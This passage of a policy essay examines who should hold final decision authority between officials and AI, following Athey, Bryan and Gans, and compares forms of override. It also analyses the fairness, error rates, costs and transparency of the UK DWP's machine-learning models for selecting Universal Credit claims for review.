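All three methods treat error rates as fixed, but people may work less carefully when their judgement matters less. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) uses a mathematical model to examine who should have the final say when a person's effort depends on whether they have it.

In the model, an organisation has to choose among several options without knowing which is which. An official discovers what the options are worth with probability e, and a higher e takes more effort. An AI discovers it with probability E and needs no effort. The AI always picks the option that is best for the organisation, which has a value of 1. The official picks a personal favourite, worth only a to the organisation, where a is between 0 and 1. Whoever has the final say uses the other's finding if they have none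 of their own. The organisation can therefore expect

a × e + E × (1 − e) if the official decides, and

E + a × e × (1 − E) if the AI decides.

If the AI has the final say, the official's work affects the outcome only when the AI finds nothing. This has probability 1 − E, where E is the AI's success rate. In a simple version of the model, the official's effort is also 1 − E, so it falls from 50% to 20% as E rises from 50% to 80%. Athey and colleagues describe this drop in effort as falling "asleep at the wheel".

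Giving officials the final say helps but does not remove the problem, because the AI will still provide an acceptable answer if they do nothing. If the AI's choice is worth half as much to the official as the official's own favourite, effort is 1 − E/2. With an AI that succeeds half the time, that makes 75%, compared with 50% when the AI has the final say. The value to the organisation is then:

| Value of the official's favourite to the organisation | No AI | Official decides, with AI | AI decides |
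|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.900 | 0.800 | 0.725 |
| 0.6 | 0.600 | 0.575 | 0.650 |

When the official wants nearly the same thing as the organisation, the official should have the final say. When their aims differ more, the AI should have it. In the first row the organisation would do best with no AI at all, because the AI discourages more useful work than it contributes. That result depends on effort responding very strongly to incentives. (The paper's shortcut formula for this version would favour the AI in every case, but it seems to have a ratio upside down. The figures above follow from the payoffs.)

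Athey and colleagues conclude that an organisation may prefer an AI that is less reliable than it could be, or one whose choices the official dislikes, because the official would stay alert in either case. A private firm might try this, but a public office would find it hard to defend giving applicants worse decisions to motivate its staff.

The paper does not test the model on real offices, and the model leaves out applicants, groups and appeals. It also assumes that officials work hard to get their own way, whereas many do so out of duty or fear of criticism. Its point about overruling is still useful. If a supervisor rejects half of all overrides, an official has half as much reason to spend an afternoon investigating whether one is needed.

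### Choosing a form of override

Leaving a decision entirely to a rule makes sense when the office can check the rule against independent answers and officials know little that isn't in the records. Valuing houses in Senegal came close to meeting these conditions. Affected people still need a way to correct the data and to reach someone who can change the result.

Letting officials reject advice makes more sense when they often have useful private information and share the office's aims. The office then has to accept that some will follow the advice more than others, and should measure how much their decisions differ.

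A limited override falls between these options and lets officials depart from the algorithm if they give a reason or get approval. It suits cases in which the algorithm is usually right but misses recognisable exceptions, such as a rapidly worsening illness. A demanding form or an unsympathetic supervisor can deter officials from using the override, which makes the algorithm's output binding in practice.

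A fourth possibility is to let only officials with a good record override the algorithm. Overrides reduce errors only when more than half are right, so if all errors are equally serious, the office would look for officials who are right more than half the time. But a good record over a few dozen overrides may be due to luck. An official who was right in 30 of 50 overrides has a success rate of 60%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 46% to 74%. Among 100 officials who each had a 50% chance of being right on any override, about 10 would do at least that well by chance. The office would need about 200 overrides from each official to have a good chance of distinguishing a true success rate of 60% from one of 50%.

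Many offices also can't tell which overrides were right. When a judge overrides the algorithm to detain a defendant, no one can observe what the defendant would have done if released, a problem known as selective labels. Officials who know that their record is at stake may avoid difficult cases, and new officials can't build a record if they aren't allowed to override. The office could let new officials propose overrides and carry out a random half, which would also allow it to compare outcomes with and without the override.

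If only some officials have permission to override the algorithm, it would be unfair for an applicant's chance of an exception to depend on which official opened the file. Random assignment would give all applicants the same chance beforehand but would not help those assigned to an official without that permission. A better solution is to let any official refer a case to a colleague who can override. The office should also check each official's override record by applicant group, since an official who is right in 60% of overrides overall may do much worse with one group's cases.

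Allowing overrides by type of reason may be more practical. If 100 officials make 50 overrides each, the office has 5,000 overrides to study. If they are split equally among ten reasons, the office could estimate the success rate for each reason to within about 4 percentage points. It might learn that overrides based on a new medical letter usually help and that those based on an applicant's manner do not.

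### Selecting benefit claims for review in the UK

An algorithm can affect people even when it doesn't decide their claims. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* describes a 2026 trial at the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), the UK's welfare ministry. A machine-learning model helps choose which claims for Universal Credit, the main benefit for working-age people on low incomes, go to a Targeted Case Review. Staff then decide whether each claim is correct.

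Being chosen for a check affects claimants even before a human decides their case. They have 14 days to provide evidence and may lose their benefit if they don't, says the Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group, according to Polish Express' *Inwazyjne kontrole osób na zasiłkach i emerytów. Nowe uprawnienia DWP*. Some have to find documents that are years old. The human decision can protect a correct claim, but the claimant will already have spent weeks worrying.

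The most useful public figures on fairness concern an older DWP model, so they can only suggest what to look for in the trial. That model scores requests for advances, which are loans to people waiting for their first payment. Staff review the requests with high scores and approve or refuse them. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025) compares groups in two ways. It reports how likely the model was to refer a request to staff, and how likely staff were to refuse a referred request, which DWP counts as a correct referral:

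| Group | Compared with | Relative chance of referral | Relative chance that a referral was correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Aged 66 and over | Aged 35–44 | 49.24 | 0.23 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| Reported an illness | No reported illness | 0.37 | 0.55 |

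Referrals of non-UK nationals were about as likely to be correct as those of UK nationals. But non-UK nationals were 2.27 times as likely to be referred, so they were at least 2.27 times as likely to be referred and then approved. For people aged 55–65, the equivalent figure is at least 2.8.

DWP treats it as a good sign when both ratios are above 1 or both are below 1, but this is a poor test. The results for couples pass it, even though a couple's referral was only about a quarter as likely to be correct as a single claimant's. That difference suggests that the model referred couples too readily. Average rates can mislead here, because the model's cut-off mainly affects borderline requests, but a difference this large still needs to be explained.

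The Administrative Fairness Lab says earlier DWP tools disproportionately flagged older, disabled and non-UK claimants. The table supports this for older people and non-UK nationals. People who reported an illness were less likely to be referred, but reporting an illness is not the same as being disabled, and the Lab's claim also covers other tools.

DWP calls a disparity "notable" if the ratio falls outside the range 0.80 to 1.25. If this range had been a strict limit on referrals, the model would have failed for non-UK nationals and for four of the five age groups that DWP compared with people aged 35–44. If the limit had applied to correct referrals, the model would have passed for non-UK nationals but failed for couples. DWP used the range only to decide what needed attention. It concluded that the model was still "reasonable and proportionate" and promised to retrain it.

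A limit on ratios can also give a very different impression from a limit on percentage points. Nobody can face referral more than 100% of the time, so a ratio of 49.24 means that the model referred at most about 2% of requests from people aged 35–44. The rate for people aged 55–65 was therefore at most 5.7%, and the gap at most 3.7 points. (Only 0.1% of the requests came from people aged 66 and over, so their own ratio is unreliable.)

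One way to enforce a limit would be to give each age group a fixed share of the reviews. Moon and Guha contrast fixed shares with ranking everyone by priority as ways to allocate scarce help. Fixed shares would stop reviews from concentrating on one group, but staff would check some low-risk claims while leaving riskier ones in other groups unchecked.

A limit on the gap between groups can't work unless someone measures the gap. Too few of the claimants flagged by the model had answered the equality questions from the UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), so age was the only legally protected characteristic that DWP could test. It couldn't say whether the model treated people differently by race or sex.

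### Is it enough if one review in five finds an error?

Critics point out that only 21% of reviews find an error. DWP's figures match this, so the dispute is about how to interpret it. DWP's *Targeted Case Review Management Information* (2025) reports that staff completed 1,149,940 reviews in the three years to March 2025 and found 243,600 incorrect claims, including some underpayments. The share of reviews that found an error fell from 32% in the first year to 20% in the third, as the number of reviews rose from about 24,000 to about 924,000. DWP may have started with the cases where errors were easiest to find, although *DWP's Targeted Case Review*, by the UK anti-poverty charity CPAG, reports that the reviews began with lower-risk claims.

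When 20% of reviews find an error, staff carry out four fruitless reviews for every one that does. Whether that is too many depends on how the value of correcting an error compares with the burden of a fruitless review. In 2024–25, DWP estimated savings of £901 million and carried out about 736,000 fruitless reviews. That is about £1,200 in savings per fruitless review, before staff costs. Sir Peter Schofield, then DWP's most senior official, told a parliamentary committee that the reviews had initially returned £7 for each £1 spent, but later corrected this to say that DWP had expected that return. If the reviews achieved it, about £1,050 would remain after staff costs. On these figures, the programme does more good than harm unless the harm to the claimant from a fruitless review, in time, stress and lost income, is worth more than £1,050.

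This break-even value favours the programme because the savings include payments that DWP assumes would have continued, and because the calculation gives equal weight to a pound saved by the government and a pound lost by someone on a low income.

The trial model could find more errors but spread fruitless reviews less evenly among claimants. If it raises the share of reviews that find an error from 20% to 25%, staff find 50 more errors and carry out 50 fewer fruitless reviews per 1,000 reviews. Current reviews find one error for every four fruitless reviews, so anyone who thinks they are worthwhile must value finding an error at least as much as avoiding four fruitless reviews. The improvement is therefore worth at least as much as avoiding 250 fruitless reviews. If the model also shifts 100 fruitless reviews from younger to older claimants, it is still better on a weighted sum unless each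 shift adds harm equal to at least 2.5 fruitless reviews. Someone who sets a limit on disparity might still reject it.

Better targeting does not guarantee large savings. The advances model was 2.9 times as good as random selection at finding fraud, but *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* (Trendall, 2026) reports that the model had directly saved less than £5 million over three years, from about 7,000 refused requests. DWP did not say whether this exceeded the cost of the model. The comparison with random selection doesn't show whether the model was better than the methods it might replace.

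### Who can question the selection?

DWP doesn't tell the staff who review advances whether the model flagged a request, and it mixes in requests chosen at random. This is a sensible protection against automation bias, but it also means the official who speaks to the claimant can't explain why the request was selected. In the trial of case reviews, DWP says it must keep some of the model's criteria confidential so that people can't use them to cheat.

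Secrecy makes it more important that someone independent can check the model. IMA's *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) describes one such check, which looked at whether the advances model discriminated by nationality. The IMA, which monitors the rights of EU citizens in the UK, saw classified information, accepted that the model did not use nationality or anything similar as a risk factor, and took no further action. DWP had to answer questions, but the public can't judge the answers. A model that leaves out nationality can still flag non-UK nationals more often, as DWP's own figures show.

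DWP has published a transparency record for the advances model but withheld the contents of 17 fields. Caroline Selman of the Public Law Project, a legal charity, told Trendall that people can challenge a refused freedom of information request but have no equivalent way to challenge what a department leaves out of these records.

### Costs that an evaluation could miss

An evaluation that compares savings with staff costs leaves out the hours that claimants spend gathering evidence. It could also count some of the harm as savings, for example if someone with a correct claim gives up because they can't find a document in time and DWP records the closed claim as an error found. The advances analysis has a similar weakness, because it treats every refusal by staff as proof that the model was right.

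Benefits can also be overpaid or underpaid. Wired-Gov's *DWP warned over extensive new bank account check powers* reports a parliamentary committee's findings that the government overpaid £9.5 billion in benefits in 2024–25. Official errors led to underpayments of £1.2 billion, and people missed out on about £3.7 billion more because they had not reported a change such as a worsening disability. A model that learns to find overpayments may rarely select people who are owed money. DWP's published share of incorrect claims counts overpayments and underpayments together, so it would not show whether the model was missing these people.

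Some losses build up over time. A model that wrongly scores someone as high-risk may select them repeatedly, which is why the Administrative Fairness Lab wants to limit reviews to one per person a year. Staff who see only the claims a model selects may lose their sense of what an ordinary claim looks like. If DWP reviewed only high-scoring claims, without checking others at random, it would stop learning about errors in the rest.

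The trial should also examine how staff respond to the model. Ugale (2026) argues in *Bias in the Loop* that agencies should use pilots to find out how fraud examiners actually use AI tools, as well as whether the model is accurate.

Evidence on how reviews affect claimants is only beginning to appear. For *Fraud and Fair Process in Benefits Administration*, Bennett, Meers and Tomlinson (2026) interviewed 22 people who had been through a review. DWP could find out how common these experiences are by surveying a random sample of reviewed claimants, including those whose claims were correct and those who stopped replying.
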